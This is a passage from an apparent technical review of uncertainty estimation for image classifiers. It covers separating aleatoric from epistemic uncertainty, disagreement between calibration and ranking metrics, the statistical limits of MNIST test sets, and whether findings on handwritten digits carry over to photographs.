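Sometimes the user knows the aleatoric uncertainty in advance, for instance from a scanner's noise level. Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich (2025), in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Explicitly Model Input Uncertainty?*, built networks with two inputs, one for the image and one for its noise. They trained the networks on Fashion-MNIST at a noise level of 0.1 and tested them at levels from 0 to 0.3. A network that uses the second input properly should become less confident as the stated noise rises.

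Flipout, a form of SVI, and an ensemble of five networks became less confident, but an ordinary network, MC dropout and DropConnect (which switches off random weights instead of units) did not. According to the paper's abstract, both ensembles and Flipout succeed, but according to its introduction, only ensembles are reliable, and only to some extent. The conclusion takes a position between these two, with Flipout ranked second. The results for ECE were inconclusive.

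The drop in confidence may reflect epistemic uncertainty about an unfamiliar second input. Training used a single noise level, so the networks had no examples from which to learn what a higher one means. A test on Two Moons, a toy problem with two interlocking groups of points, supports this explanation. When Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich trained on five noise levels, the confidence of most methods barely changed with the level.

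The second input was also an odd description of noise, because its values were drawn at random around zero and about half were negative, which a standard deviation can't be.

### Artificial ambiguity and easy clothing

A neural network generated Dirty-MNIST's ambiguous digits by decoding mixtures of encoded digits, so they may have a blur or texture that handwritten digits lack. A classifier could then tell them apart from MNIST digits by that alone. Classifiers supplied the label probabilities, so the data don't show whether people would hesitate between the same two digits.

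Mukhoti and colleagues used mutual information to filter the images they generated. If they removed those with high values, as the filter's purpose suggests, the ambiguous digits that remained were ones an ensemble already agreed on. A later finding that ambiguous digits have low mutual information would then be partly a result of the filtering. They replaced the original classifiers with new ones, but new networks trained on similar digits will probably agree about many of the same images.

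The networks also train on 60,000 ambiguous digits. Without them, the training data would contain only clear digits, and the networks' uncertainty about intermediate shapes could be partly epistemic. The I's and L's in EMNIST would make a more natural test, since people wrote them and networks often confuse them.

Fashion-MNIST images are easy to detect as unfamiliar, and the entropy split may fail on harder sets. Steger, Knoll and colleagues (2024), in *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles*, cite evidence that an ensemble's epistemic estimate doesn't reliably detect changes in the data, and that a single model's aleatoric estimate has sometimes detected unfamiliar images better. This can happen when the ensemble's members are too similar. If all five are unsure about a letter in the same way, the split treats the letter as an ambiguous digit.

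Their remedy is to give one network several output layers and train these to make different predictions on unlabelled images from another dataset, such as EMNIST images for an MNIST network. When no such images are available, they instead shuffle patches of the training images to destroy the shapes. The method addresses the cause directly, but EMNIST letters are no longer a fair test of unfamiliar inputs for an MNIST network that was trained on them in this way.

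### Whether the two estimates can be independent

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) found that the aleatoric and epistemic estimates from such splits are highly correlated, and concluded that they are not separate. The second estimate adds little information if it nearly always rises and falls with the first. According to de Jong and colleagues, the correlations were at least 0.88 on CIFAR-10 and 0.78 on ImageNet.

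In the 2026 version of their paper, de Jong and colleagues reply that correlation is the wrong test. Suppose hasty writers produce digits that are both ambiguous and rare in the training data. The true uncertainties are then correlated, so two accurate estimates must be too. This argument removes an objection but doesn't prove that any method succeeds, since using total entropy for both estimates would also make them perfectly correlated.

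They propose two conditions instead. Each estimate must change with its own kind of uncertainty, and it must stay the same when only the other kind changes. To check this, they retrained networks on 1% to 100% of the data, which should change only epistemic uncertainty. They then retrained them with 0% to 100% of the training labels shuffled, which should mainly change aleatoric uncertainty. They used CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST, a wine dataset and recordings of brain activity.

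With the entropy split, shuffled labels had only a small effect on the epistemic estimate. But the aleatoric estimate usually rose as the training set grew, when it should have stayed level, and its correlation with the true epistemic uncertainty was about 0.6. A likely reason is that networks trained on little data memorise it and classify nearly every image confidently, so they would underestimate ambiguity. An alternative that predicts a variance for each logit did worse, and no method fully met both conditions.

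Dirty-MNIST shows a similar pattern. Mukhoti and colleagues trained on 1%, 2% and 10% of it and describe the softmax entropy as roughly constant, but the averages were 0.74, 0.66 and 0.83, a rise of about a quarter between the last two sizes. The mutual information of an ensemble fell from 0.048 to 0.029 over the same range, as it should.

Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, attribute much of the poor separation between epistemic and aleatoric estimates to training. They replaced 10% to 50% of the Fashion-MNIST training labels at random and divided the percentage change in the epistemic estimate by the percentage change in the aleatoric one, so a ratio of 0 means perfect separation. For mutual information, the ratio was at most 0.023 when they trained a Bayesian network from start to finish, which means that doubling the aleatoric estimate would change the epistemic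 one by at most about 2%. On CIFAR-10, the ratio was at most 0.04 with full training but between 0.74 and 1.83 when they added a Bayesian output layer to a frozen, pretrained network.

This is a good reply to the claim that separation is impossible, but it covers only half of the problem. Toure and Stephens changed the labels but didn't test whether the aleatoric estimate stays level as the training set grows. The entropy split already handled label changes fairly well in de Jong and colleagues' experiments. The two CIFAR-10 networks also had different architectures, so the gap between them may not be due to training alone.

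In evidential networks, the training objective causes part of the leak of aleatoric uncertainty into the epistemic estimate. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) analyses a version that predicts numbers instead of classes, where the epistemic estimate is the aleatoric estimate divided by ν, which represents the amount of evidence. The usual penalty on errors pushes ν down with an average force proportional to the noise, so noisy regions get a higher epistemic estimate even if the network has learned them as well as less noisy ones.

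Other defenders train each estimate separately. In *Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026), one output predicts the model's errors and another predicts how much human annotators disagree. The paper shows that the two estimates become uncorrelated if, among other conditions, errors and disagreement are nearly uncorrelated. Errors and disagreement are probably correlated on handwriting, since human readers would also disagree about many of the I's and L's that networks confuse.

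DDU avoids much of the dispute by first checking whether an image is familiar and using the entropy only if it is. Mukhoti and colleagues point out that aleatoric uncertainty has no meaning for a coat shown to a digit classifier, because a coat has no distribution of correct digits. A blurred letter K would therefore count only as unfamiliar. This would matter little to the post office, because a clerk who gets the envelope will notice the blur.

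## Whether the metrics agree on the best method

A post office might need trustworthy probabilities (measured by ECE), a good list of answers to check (failure AUROC), or a warning about stray letters (OOD AUROC). If all three metrics always ranked the same method first, the post office could choose that method without deciding which of these it needed. If the metrics disagree, a paper that reports only one of them covers only one need. *Towards Clear Expectations for Uncertainty Estimation* (Bouvier, Maggio and colleagues, 2022) compared the tests in eight papers on uncertainty and found no shared standard. Some papers measured only calibration, while others measured only the effect of rejecting doubtful predictions.

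### The same order with different confidences

The table below lists the scores for the ten invented predictions and for two altered versions of the classifier, which give the same answers in the same order of confidence. The recalibrated version assigns the seven most confident predictions confidences from 0.89 down to 0.83, in steps of 0.01, and assigns the other three 0.35, 0.33 and 0.31. The halved version divides every original confidence by two.

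| Measure | Question it answers | Original | Recalibrated | Halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, five bins | Does confidence match accuracy? | 0.130 | 0.003 | 0.285 |
| Brier score, top label | Are the confidences both calibrated and informative? | 0.180 | 0.153 | 0.260 |
| NLL, top label | The same, with a heavier penalty for confident errors | 0.589 | 0.478 | 0.711 |
| Failure AUROC | Do correct answers get higher confidence than wrong ones? | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
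| AURC | How high is the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over coverage? | 0.153 | 0.153 | 0.153 |
| AUGRC | How often does an error slip through, averaged over coverage? | 0.110 | 0.110 | 0.110 |
| OOD AUROC | Do clean digits get higher confidence than rotated ones? | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

ECE falls almost to zero in one version and more than doubles in the other. The four ranking metrics don't change, because they use only the order of the uncertainty scores.

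Whether the difference matters depends on how the post office uses the confidences. Suppose an error costs 100 cents and a check costs 10, as before, and the post office accepts every answer with confidence above 90% and checks the rest. With the original confidences, it accepts five answers, one of them wrong, and pays 150 cents, 100 for the error and 50 for five checks. With the recalibrated ones, it accepts none and pays 100 cents for ten checks. But if a clerk always checks the three answers with the lowest confidence, all three versions cost the same.

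*Legitimate ground-truth-free metrics for deep uncertainty classification scoring* (2024) makes the same point with temperature scaling on synthetic data, where different temperatures gave different ECEs but left two ranking metrics unchanged. With two classes, the ranking metrics can't change, because temperature scaling keeps the images in the same order of confidence. With ten classes, it can change that order, although it never changes the order of the classes within an image. Suppose one image has a single plausible alternative class, with a logit 2 below the top class's, and another has nine equally plausible alternatives, each 4.3 below. At a temperature of 1, the images' confidences are 0.88 and 0.89. At a temperature of 2, they are 0.73 and 0.49, so the second image now ranks below the first.

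Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv studied 523 pretrained ImageNet classifiers in *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023) and found that temperature scaling usually improved both failure AUROC and ECE. Most of the networks whose failure AUROC improved had a fitted temperature below 1, and temperatures above 1 tended to lower it.

Galil and colleagues also describe two imaginary models that predict whether a share will rise, fall or stay level. Model A is right 95% of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.95. Model B is right only 40% of the time, but reports 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever it is wrong. A scores better on ECE (0 against 0.40), AURC (0.05 against 0.23) and AUGRC (0.025 against 0.18). B scores better on failure AUROC (1 against A's 0.5). An investor who is free to skip any share would also prefer B, because the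 predictions it makes with 0.6 confidence are never wrong.

The post office might choose either method, depending on how much an error costs. If an error cost 100 cents, the post office would accept every answer from A and lose 5 cents per digit on average. With B, a clerk would check 60% of the digits, at an average cost of 6 cents per digit. If an error cost 200 cents, A would cost 10 cents per digit and B would still cost 6.

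### Agreement in two large comparisons

Invented examples show that the measures can disagree, but not how often. The two largest relevant comparisons used photographs, so neither is evidence about digits. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh reimplemented nineteen methods, including ensembles, MC dropout, EDL, DDU and temperature scaling. They trained each method five times, ranked the methods on each measure and calculated the rank correlation between every pair of measures. The table reverses the sign of ECE, so a positive correlation always means agreement.

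| Pair of measures | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Failure AUROC and ECE | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Failure AUROC and detection of altered images | −0.09 | 0.63 |
| ECE and detection of altered images | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Failure AUROC and area under the accuracy-rejection curve | 0.37 | 0.88 |
| Area under the accuracy-rejection curve and plain accuracy | 0.91 | 0.85 |

On ImageNet, a different method did best on each of four measures. EDL had the best failure AUROC, and a deep ensemble had the largest area under the accuracy-rejection curve. The Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian around the trained weights of the last layer, had the lowest ECE. The Mahalanobis method, which measures an image's distance from each class in the network's internal representation, was best at detecting altered images but worst on failure AUROC. Its training had included altered images of the same severity,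 and *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* reports that ensembles were better at detecting more severely altered ones.

The Laplace approximation and temperature scaling had about the same failure AUROC as an ordinary network but a far lower ECE. The recalibrated version of the invented classifier showed much the same pattern.

The low correlations are imprecise because only eighteen methods were tested on ImageNet. Each method contributed three versions of its score, but these are closely related and add little independent evidence. With eighteen unrelated methods, chance would often produce a correlation of 0.2 in either direction. The detection test also used corrupted photographs, whose labels are still valid, and a test with unfamiliar classes might agree better or worse with the other measures.

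Galil and colleagues compared networks rather than uncertainty methods, since nearly all their results use plain softmax confidence. Across the 523 networks, failure AUROC and ECE agreed moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.44 on the same sign convention. But the correlation varied widely between families of networks. It was 0.74 among 33 ResNets, a standard type of convolutional network, and −0.76 among 28 XCiTs, a type of transformer. The XCiT correlation was negative because the larger XCiTs had better calibration but worse failure AUROC. A researcher who tested only one family could therefore conclude that the two metrics agree or that they conflict, depending on the family.

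The metrics can still agree on a winner. One group of vision transformers beat every other family on failure AUROC, ECE and the share of images a network can classify with 99% accuracy. MC dropout consistently lowered failure AUROC compared with the same network's plain confidence, but Galil and colleagues report from a companion study that it did well on images of unfamiliar classes.

### No measurement on handwriting

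No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how well these metrics agree on MNIST or EMNIST. The closest is by Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions*. They tested Bayesian, ensemble, evidential and credal methods on MNIST and two sets of photographs, but their aim was to replace several measures with one. They turn each method's output into a credal set, a range of possible predictions, and score it as

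$$\mathcal{E} = d(y,\hat{y}) + \lambda\,\mathrm{NS}$$

Here *d* is the distance from the correct label to the nearest corner of the set, and NS measures how imprecise the set is. Lower totals are better. For a network that gives a single prediction, NS is zero and the average score is the ordinary NLL.

A single number doesn't settle the choice between views, because the user has to choose the weight λ, which can decide the winner. Suppose that, for an image of a 4, two ensemble members give class 4 probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and put the rest on 9. The set that contains both predictions has a distance of 0.105 and an imprecision of 0.555, while their 50–50 average has a distance of 0.693 and no imprecision. The set wins if λ is 1 (0.66 against 0.69) and loses if λ is 2 (1.21 against 0.69).

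*No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) measures the consistency of metrics on MNIST, but these metrics evaluate explanations of uncertainty, such as which pixels made the prediction uncertain, rather than the uncertainty scores themselves.

Newer studies of text models also found that metrics disagree. *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026) compared metrics for text classifiers in several languages. Calibration metrics mostly agreed with one another, as did measures of error detection, but the two groups agreed little with each other. Two summary metrics for selective prediction agreed well in Arabic and Hindi but were almost uncorrelated in English and Russian. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested 80 language models on a multiple-choice exam and found that well-calibrated models were not necessarily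 good at giving wrong answers lower confidence than right ones.

Ovadia and colleagues showed on rotated MNIST digits that accuracy and the Brier score can favour different methods. Anyone with the stored predictions from such an experiment could calculate the missing correlations without training another network.

### Why accuracy confuses the comparison

The errors that remain in a more accurate classifier tend to be harder to find. Suppose a classifier misreads 100 of 1,000 digits. Eighty of these are smudged and get lower confidence than every correct answer, while the other 20 get the same spread of confidence as the correct answers. The failure AUROC is 0.90. A better classifier reads the 80 smudged digits correctly, with the same spread of confidence as its other correct answers, and misreads only the other 20. Its failure AUROC is 0.50, no better than a random order.

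The better classifier is still preferable. If a clerk checks the 80 least confident answers, 20 errors remain with the weaker classifier and about 18 with the better one, even though its confidence does not help the clerk find errors.

This effect may partly explain EDL's success on ImageNet. EDL and another evidential method, PostNet, had the best failure AUROC but lower accuracy than many rivals, and they lost their advantage when Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh compared methods at similar accuracy. Tao and colleagues found a more extreme case with one of their scores, which used a second model to rate how much a model's answers hedged. Some of the smallest models did well on failure AUROC because they often failed to follow the instructions, and the second model rated such answers as highly uncertain. Many of those answers were also wrong, so the errors were easy to find for a reason that had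 little to do with the models' knowledge.

The area under the accuracy-rejection curve has the opposite problem, since it mostly follows accuracy. Galil and colleagues therefore prefer failure AUROC when accuracies differ, or the largest coverage at which a network reaches a required accuracy. In their example, EfficientNet-V2-XL had better accuracy and AURC than a small vision transformer, but no threshold gave it 95% accuracy on the images it accepted. The transformer exceeded 95% whenever it accepted fewer than half of the images. Comparing coverage at the required accuracy is more useful for a user with a fixed requirement. Failure AUROC is a weaker remedy because it still depends on how hard the errors are to find, even though it doesn't depend on how many there are.

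Bouvier and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing scores on the same model's answers, so that every score is tested on the same errors. An ensemble's answers differ from a single network's, so a tester can't fairly compare the ensemble's disagreement with the single network's confidence. The tester should compare it with the ensemble's own averaged confidence and report the ensemble's gain in accuracy separately.

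### Seventy-eight errors

Mu and Gilmer's simple network classified 99.22% of the 10,000 clean test digits correctly, which leaves 78 errors. The standard error of its error rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.0078 \times 0.9922}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.0009$$

or about 0.09 percentage points. If someone collected another 10,000 digits of the same kind, the network could easily make anywhere from 60 to 96 errors.

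Failure AUROC is just as imprecise, because it depends on how those 78 errors rank. By a common approximation, a failure AUROC of 0.95 would have a standard error of about 0.017, so without a more careful test, a lead of 0.01 is only weak evidence that one method is better than another.

Perturbation helps by producing more errors to rank. The same network made about 930 errors per 10,000 images on MNIST-C, which would reduce the standard error of the same failure AUROC to about 0.005. But the 15 corrupted sets all contain the same 10,000 digits, so one badly written 7 may produce 15 related errors. If a tester pools the sets without resampling each digit together with all its corrupted copies, the results will look more certain than they are. A method that ranks errors well on corrupted images also may not do so on clean ones.

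Testing on more digits also yields more errors, without altering the images. Yadav and Bottou reconstructed the 50,000 test digits left out of MNIST. Their network misread 1.08% of them, or about 540 digits. Error rates were slightly higher on these digits than on the usual test set, but the classifiers ranked in broadly the same order.

They explain this stability by pairing. When two classifiers read the same digits, the ones that both get right or both get wrong don't help to separate them. If *n*₁₂ is the number of digits that only the first classifier misreads, and *n*₂₁ the number that only the second misreads, the first is worse with 95% confidence when

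$$n_{12} - n_{21} \ge 1.7\sqrt{n_{12}+n_{21}}$$

Suppose two networks make 78 and 68 errors. If they share 60 of these, they have 18 and 8 unshared errors, and the difference of 10 exceeds the required 8.7. If they share only 40, they have 38 and 28 unshared errors, and the required difference rises to 13.8. Whether a given gap in accuracy is convincing therefore depends on how much the errors overlap. Yadav and Bottou note that four extra errors can be enough, but this holds only if the second classifier makes no errors that the first avoids.

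Pairing also makes repeated use of the test set less harmful. In another of their examples, one classifier makes 200 errors, 40 of which a second classifier avoids. The second makes 170 errors, 10 of which the first avoids. The conclusion that the first is worse still holds after correcting for up to 4,545 such comparisons. By contrast, correcting for only 50 experiments gives the first classifier's 2% error rate an error bar of ±0.5 percentage points, which includes the second's 1.7%.

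The formula applies to error rates. For ECE or failure AUROC, a tester can resample the test set, as Traub and colleagues did, and count how often the difference between the two methods changes sign.

A paired test on two trained networks shows only that one network is better than the other. Retraining with the same method from a different random start gives a different network, which might reverse the result. Comparing methods therefore requires repeated training to measure this variation, as well as paired resampling to account for the choice of test digits.

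### Which simple baselines to include

Even a reliable lead means little if the methods it beats are weak. Bouvier and colleagues tested uncertainty scores on seven datasets of tabular records, such as bank customers and heart patients. They used the model's own confidence as the baseline for finding errors, and the average distance to the ten nearest training records with the same label as the baseline for detecting unfamiliar records. The table shows the results for an ensemble of ten networks, averaged over the datasets.

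| Score | Failure AUROC | OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Total uncertainty | 0.798 | 0.506 |
| Aleatoric uncertainty | 0.796 | 0.470 |
| Epistemic uncertainty | 0.748 | 0.579 |
| Simple baseline for the task | 0.798 | 0.639 |

The elaborate scores never beat the baseline, which is the ensemble's confidence. Total uncertainty tied with it at 0.798, as expected if total uncertainty is the entropy of the average prediction. Every task had two classes, and with two classes this entropy ranks the records in the same order as confidence. With ten digits the two orders can differ. Because the baseline also uses the ensemble, the tie doesn't show that the ensemble was unnecessary, but a single network's confidence scored 0.793, which suggests that the ensemble added little on these data.

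The result for unfamiliar records is more striking, since the distance score doesn't use the classifier. But these records described people or items from a left-out group, such as students among bank customers. They still belonged to the known classes, so detecting them is a different task from detecting letters among digits.

These findings show which simple scores a digit study should include, though not that such scores are enough for handwriting. A study should compare any new score for finding errors with the confidence of the same network, before and after temperature scaling. It should compare any detector of unfamiliar images with the distance to the nearest training digits, which takes little computation on 784 pixels. For tests with clothing images, average brightness is an even simpler baseline.

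*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review of the field, recommends comparing methods that use equal amounts of computation where possible, because much of the apparent advantage of ensembles comes with several times as much training computation. A study that compares an ensemble of five with one small network should therefore also include a single network trained with five times as much computation as the small one.

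## Whether results on handwritten characters carry over to other data

Ovadia and colleagues tested uncertainty methods on digits, photographs, text and records of online advertisements. SVI did best on the shifted digits, but they found it difficult to get working on larger datasets. Deep ensembles did best on almost everything else. The researchers warn that the ranking of methods on MNIST doesn't reflect their ranking on other datasets.

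Results like this are the main argument against testing on digits. The main argument in favour is cost.

### What small images make possible

A colour photograph at the usual ImageNet size of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 pixel values, 192 times as many as an MNIST image, which has 784. In *Morpho-MNIST*, Castro, Tan and colleagues (2019) attribute MNIST's popularity partly to its low demands on memory and computation and to the ease of comparing new results with old ones. Mu and Gilmer add that speed matters most in prototyping, when researchers want to try many versions of an idea.

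Training on handwritten characters also takes little computation, so experiments can be repeated more often. Ovadia and colleagues ran their digit experiment ten times. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark of about 40 methods for detecting unfamiliar images, trained each method three times on the smaller photograph datasets but only once on the full ImageNet. Three of the methods needed more computation on ImageNet than the team had available. Repetition matters because results can vary widely between runs. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the detector OpenGAN had an average AUROC of 54.6% on the easier sets of unfamiliar images, with a standard deviation of 15.5 points between runs, so a single run could have made it look either useful or worse than guessing.

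Some Bayesian methods are practical to apply in full only on small networks. Ovadia and colleagues learned a distribution over the weights of every layer in their digit network. They did this for only one layer in each block of their CIFAR-10 network, where they also had to remove a standard component that stabilises training, change the activation function and tune the starting values carefully. New hardware has similar limits. The low-precision SVI networks tested on Dirty-MNIST had two hidden layers of 100 units, which is enough for digits but far too small for most photographs.

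Digits are also simple enough to measure. Castro and colleagues' program enlarges a digit, turns it into pure black and white, and finds the centre line of each stroke. The length of this line approximates the distance the pen travelled, and twice the average distance from the line to the nearest edge gives the stroke's thickness. The program also measures slant, width and height. It can thin the strokes by about 70%, double their thickness, swell one spot, or break a stroke. A tester can therefore plot a network's uncertainty against stroke thickness while the rest of the digit stays almost the same. Differences between photographs, such as two pictures of dogs, are much harder to measure.

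Defenders of digit tests can also argue that a method that fails on the simplest images is unlikely to handle harder ones. Researchers could then test methods on digits first, which takes little computation, and use harder images only for the methods that pass.

### Close to the ceiling

In February 1999, error rates on Yann LeCun's public list of MNIST results ranged from 12% for a linear classifier to 0.7% for a combination of LeNet-4 networks. Hardt and Recht (*Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, 2021) write that many convolutional networks now get below 0.5% without difficulty, that the best misread only a few odd digits, and that researchers widely consider MNIST too easy. A model with an error rate below 0.5% makes fewer than 50 errors on the 10,000 test images, so a test of how well its uncertainty picks out errors has fewer than 50 examples of them.

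Some of those errors may be mistakes in the labels. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimates that an average of at least 3.3% of labels are wrong across the test sets of ten popular datasets. A program flagged suspicious labels, and people checked them. The share of wrong labels in MNIST is probably much smaller, since the predictions of good networks match more than 99.5% of its test labels.

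Even a few wrong labels can distort a test of uncertainty estimates. Suppose 15 of the 10,000 test labels are wrong, and a network classifies those 15 digits correctly, with the same spread of confidence as its other correct answers. By the official labels, the network makes 78 errors, but only 63 are real. If all 63 get lower confidence than every correct answer, the confidence ranking is perfect. Yet with the official labels, the network's failure AUROC is only about 0.90, and its AURC is about 75 times what it would be with correct labels.

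The 2021 study found that removing or correcting the wrong labels didn't change the ranking of the models. This suggests that comparisons of accuracy are still sound, but rankings could change under measures such as AURC, which give confident errors the most weight.

Researchers can get more errors without altering any images by using harder handwriting. Hardt and Recht describe an older set of 9,298 digits from the US Postal Service that is harder to classify than MNIST. It includes a noticeable share of digits that people can't read, so it would also provide natural ambiguity.

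The small number of errors seems a more serious problem than the risk that researchers have fitted their methods to the same 10,000 test digits over 25 years, at least for comparisons of accuracy. Choices made on those digits mostly also worked well on QMNIST50K, the lost digits that Yadav and Bottou reconstructed. For a classifier that compares each digit with its nearest neighbours, the best number of neighbours was the same on both sets. For networks with one hidden layer, the best size was 700 units on the old digits and 1,100 on the lost ones, but all sizes from 300 to 1,100 did about equally well.

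### Pixels that are almost black or white

Most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, and a network can exploit this in ways that would not work on photographs. The clearest evidence comes from adversarial training, in which a network trains on images with small changes designed to mislead it. Earlier research had found that adversarial training improved accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, but Mu and Gilmer tested three adversarially trained networks on MNIST-C and found that it reduced accuracy.

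| Test images | Ordinary network | Three adversarially trained networks | Capsule network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.22% | 98.40–98.93% | 99.39% |
| Brightness | 97.32% | 10.36–44.64% | 19.67% |
| Fog | 91.68% | 50.08–65.21% | 16.31% |
| Impulse noise | 95.20% | 50.26–57.47% | 85.45% |
| Stripe | 91.47% | 62.54–80.20% | 30.30% |
| Shot noise | 98.26% | 98.05–98.38% | 98.27% |
| Canny edges | 67.17% | 79.76–82.62% | 78.47% |
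| Mean, including clean | 91.21% | 78.86–81.14% | 77.60% |

Mu and Gilmer point to a likely reason. Earlier work had found that one of the adversarially trained networks resists attacks by thresholding each pixel at about 0.5. If an attacker can change each pixel by at most 0.3, black pixels stay below 0.5 and white ones above it, so thresholding removes the attack completely. But if brighter light raises every background pixel from 0 to 0.6, thresholding turns the whole image white. Brightness, fog, impulse noise and the stripe, which all change some pixels by large amounts, account for about four fifths of the accuracy this network loses compared with the ordinary one. Many pixels in a photograph are near 0.5, so thresholding would destroy much of the picture, and a network has to resist attacks in some other way.

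Thresholding may be only part of the explanation. The capsule network had no adversarial training, yet it also failed on bright and foggy digits, so digit classifiers may come to depend on a black background in several ways. The networks also differ in architecture, which could account for part of the gap.

The experiment measured accuracy rather than uncertainty, but it weakens the case for using digits to screen methods first, because a method can fail on digits for reasons specific to digits. A researcher who first tried adversarial training on corrupted digits would have dropped a technique that helps on photographs.

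MNIST digits are always centred in the frame, while Ovadia and colleagues trained their photograph networks on randomly cropped and mirrored images. Only the photograph networks were therefore trained on shifted images, so a test that uses sideways shifts measures different things in the two cases.

MNIST images also contain traces of the software that made them. Yadav and Bottou found faint repeating patterns inside thick strokes, which they attribute to a defect in the old resizing code, and more pixels with a value of exactly 128 than they could explain. A detector could use such traces to tell MNIST from other handwriting without using the shapes of the characters. Zhang and colleagues excluded two sets of photographs from their benchmark because obvious artefacts made them trivial to detect.

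### Different winners on photographs

For the photograph experiments, Ovadia and colleagues trained a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer network on ImageNet. They tested both on 16 kinds of distortion, such as noise and blur, at five strengths. All the methods had similarly low ECE under mild distortion, but ensembles had the lowest ECE and the highest accuracy under strong distortion. The ensembles' larger number of parameters doesn't seem to explain their lead, because single networks with twice as many filters did no better than smaller ones under medium or strong distortion. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of five networks was enough to get most of the benefit.

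| Data | What changes in the test | Best method | Full SVI |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | rotation and sideways shifts | SVI | best under strong shift |
| CIFAR-10 | 16 distortions, five strengths | ensemble | promising, but behind the ensemble |
| ImageNet | 16 distortions, five strengths | ensemble | hard to get working |
| Newsgroup posts | posts from other groups, other text | ensemble | hard to get working |
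| Advertisement clicks | random replacement of categories | mostly ensemble | too poor to include |

Ensembles also did best on a genomics problem. The one partial exception was the advertisement data, where MC dropout had a better Brier score than ensembles once the researchers replaced more than about 60% of the categories.

The ranking also reversed for methods that are Bayesian only in the last layer. Kompa and colleagues found that last-layer SVI and last-layer dropout had higher coverage than an ordinary network on rotated and shifted digits, but Ovadia and colleagues found that both did worse than an ordinary network on distorted photographs.

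This is strong evidence that the ranking on digits didn't predict the ranking on photographs, but it doesn't show that using digits caused the difference. The digit tests used rotations and shifts, while the photograph tests used noise, blur and weather effects. The SVI method also differed, since the photograph network used it in only some of its layers. Wrong labels at large rotation angles may also have helped SVI on the digits. A cleaner experiment would apply the same distortions and the same version of each method to digits and photographs.

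Image size is another possible cause. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018) applied their corruptions to images of 32 by 32 pixels and reported that the results don't predict robustness on larger images. If this is right, it counts against CIFAR-10 as well as MNIST. But they give the finding in one sentence without figures, and the paper is an early version of the one that introduced ImageNet-C, which has since replaced it. Ovadia and colleagues' results suggest otherwise, since their uncertainty methods ranked consistently on CIFAR-10, whose images are also 32 by 32 pixels, and ImageNet.

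For detecting unfamiliar images, however, even results on CIFAR-10 predict results on ImageNet poorly. Zhang and colleagues found no method that was consistently best across their datasets. The table gives the AUROC for five scores on "near" unfamiliar images, the hardest kind. It also gives each score's rank among the 19 that work on an already trained network and have results for both datasets.

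| Score | How it works | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | distance to similar training images inside the network | 90.6% (1st) | 71.1% (15th) |
| Temperature scaling | confidence after rescaling | 88.1% (4th) | 77.1% (3rd) |
| Confidence | largest softmax output | 88.0% (5th) | 76.0% (7th) |
| ReAct | limits unusually strong activations | 87.1% (9th) | 77.4% (2nd) |
| ASH | simplifies the internal representation | 75.3% (16th) | 78.2% (1st) |

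The rank correlation between the two columns, over all 19 scores, is only 0.28. The comparison has the same weakness as Ovadia and colleagues', because the networks and the unfamiliar images also differ between the datasets. Still, researchers who move from digits to small photographs can't assume that their results will carry over to other data.

Caprio and colleagues' CBDL had the largest area under the accuracy-rejection curve at every severity of corrupted digits. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, tested how well it detects CIFAR-100 images when CIFAR-10 is the familiar set. Its AUROC was 0.867, while three other credal methods scored 0.917 or 0.918. Success on corrupted digits was a poor reason to expect success in this test. The results don't contradict each other, because the first test measures how well a score orders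 predictions on corrupted images, the second measures detection, and CBDL was compared with different methods in each.

### Findings that carried over

Several findings hold on both digits and other data. The best documented is that temperature scaling falls short under shift. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it still helped, but the scaled models' ECE rose sharply as the distortion got stronger, and ensembles and MC dropout tended to do better. On the advertisement data, it gave a worse Brier score than no correction. More generally, Ovadia and colleagues found that good calibration on ordinary test data didn't usually carry over to shifted data.

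The advantage of ensembles over MC dropout also carried over to larger-scale data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues saw it in 2016 on a mixture of digits and printed letters. In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues found that ensembles did better than MC dropout on distorted photographs and on text, but they found an exception on heavily altered advertisement data.

Hendrycks and Gimpel observed in small experiments that confidence can help flag unfamiliar inputs even when it is a poor estimate of the probability of being correct. This has also held up on ImageNet. In Zhang and colleagues' results for unfamiliar images similar to the training classes, plain confidence was only about two points behind the best of the 19 scores, although its AUROC of 76% is too low for many uses.

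Mu and Gilmer found that training a network on 30 corruptions barely helped, on average, with a corruption it had not seen. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite similar results on photographs, where training on one kind of blur was not enough for other kinds. Yadav and Bottou found that classifiers mostly keep their order on fresh test images, which agrees with studies of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by Recht and colleagues. Both results on digits confirmed what researchers had already seen on photographs. The digits were a useful check on the finding about classifier order because Yadav and Bottou knew that their new digits came from the same source as the old ones, while Recht and colleagues could not rule out that their new photographs were harder than the originals.

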